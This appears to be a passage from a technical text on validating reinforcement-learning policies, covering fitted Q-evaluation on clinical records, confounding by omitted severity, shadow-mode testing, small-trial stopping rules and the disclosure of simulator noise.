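One approach gives weight only to records in which the doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. If they agree with it half the time at each of 13 decisions, the chance of complete agreement is 1 in 8,192, which leaves about two patients out of 17,000. Another approach, fitted Q-evaluation, uses all the records. It trains a network so that

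Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s', π(s'))

where π is the policy under test. This is the Q-learning target with the policy's own action in place of the best one. If doctors never chose that action in state s', the records don't show its result and the network has to guess.

In the diabetes experiment, fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate for both forms of Q-learning when the data kept their original timing or had decisions every 10 minutes. With two-hour and four-hour blocks, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those of the policy behind the data, for agents that at best matched that policy. Starting the predictions from the initial states of held-out patients did not expose the error, because the evaluation had been fitted to the same distorted records as the policies and reproduced the same false benefits.

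Even perfectly timed records can mislead if they omit something the doctors knew. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill. A drug raises survival from 90% to 95% in the mild cases and from 50% to 60% in the severe ones. Doctors give it to 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones, but the records don't include severity.

| Policy | Survival estimated from the records | True survival |
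|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 86% | 70% |
| Treat everybody | 63.5% | 77.5% |

The estimate ranks the policies in the wrong order, and more records of the same kind would make it more precise without correcting the order. *Medical world models* (2026) warns of this effect for any policy learned from clinical data and calls for validation in new patients.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) adds that fitted Q-evaluation can't detect whether a policy follows clinical principles. It proposes changing a patient's measurements in a controlled way and checking the policy's response against treatment guidelines. For instance, a tester could lower the recorded blood pressure and see whether the policy still withholds the drug that raises it. This test would catch some absurd policies, but it doesn't show what happens to the patient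 afterwards.

Off-policy evaluation is still useful for rejecting a policy that does badly even under favourable assumptions, but a policy that does well needs further testing before deployment.

### Shadow mode and limited trials

In shadow mode, the policy receives live data and records what it would do while a person or an existing controller stays in charge. This exposes missing readings, delays and situations unlike any in training.

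Measurements from the real system also allow a direct check of the simulator's noise. At each step, the simulator takes the action actually taken and predicts a range that should contain the next measurement 90% of the time. Over 1,000 independent steps, between about 881 and 919 measurements should fall inside their ranges. If only 800 do, the simulator understates the noise or its average prediction is wrong. Neighbouring steps are seldom independent, so the test usually needs more data.

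The policy's actions have no effect in shadow mode. If the existing controller always takes the detour, the log contains no steps along the edge, even if the new policy often recommends them. The final test is therefore a trial in which the policy has control, with limits on its actions, a person ready to take over and a stopping rule fixed in advance.

Suppose a trial allows 20 runs and stops at the second failure. The trial has a 1.7% chance of stopping early if the policy's true failure rate is 1%, and a 61% chance if the rate is 10%. It would therefore pass the worse policy 39% of the time. Stopping at the first failure would lower this to 12%, but it would also stop 18% of trials of the better policy. Small trials can catch gross errors, but evidence on rare failures has to come from the earlier tests and from monitoring after deployment.

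### What to disclose about the noise

A reader can't judge any of these tests without knowing what noise the simulator contained. The table gives an example for a warehouse robot.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the noise enters | Slips change the movement; the position sensor is exact |
| Form and size | A slip on 0.5% of steps, always one square downhill |
| Timing | Independent at each 0.1-second step; the rate is constant |
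| Evidence | Two slips in 400 logged steps, all on a dry floor |
| Noise in training and testing | Trained at 0.5%; frozen and tested from 0 to 2% |
| Known omissions | Wet patches, worn wheels, delays |
| Size of the test | 10 training runs, 1,000 episodes per noise level for each, with the number of falls |
| Software | Version, noise options switched on, seeds |

The report should give the source of each number as well as the number itself. Sun and colleagues estimated late arrivals from their records but had no data on when staff take breaks, and they state that they assumed those probabilities. If a designer tuned the noise until the policy worked on the real robot, the report should mention it, because that robot is no longer an independent test. For learned simulators and medical records, the report should also describe any averaging or resampling, which can remove noise before training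 begins.

The table should also include noise terms set to zero. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the designer measured an effect and found it negligible or never considered it.
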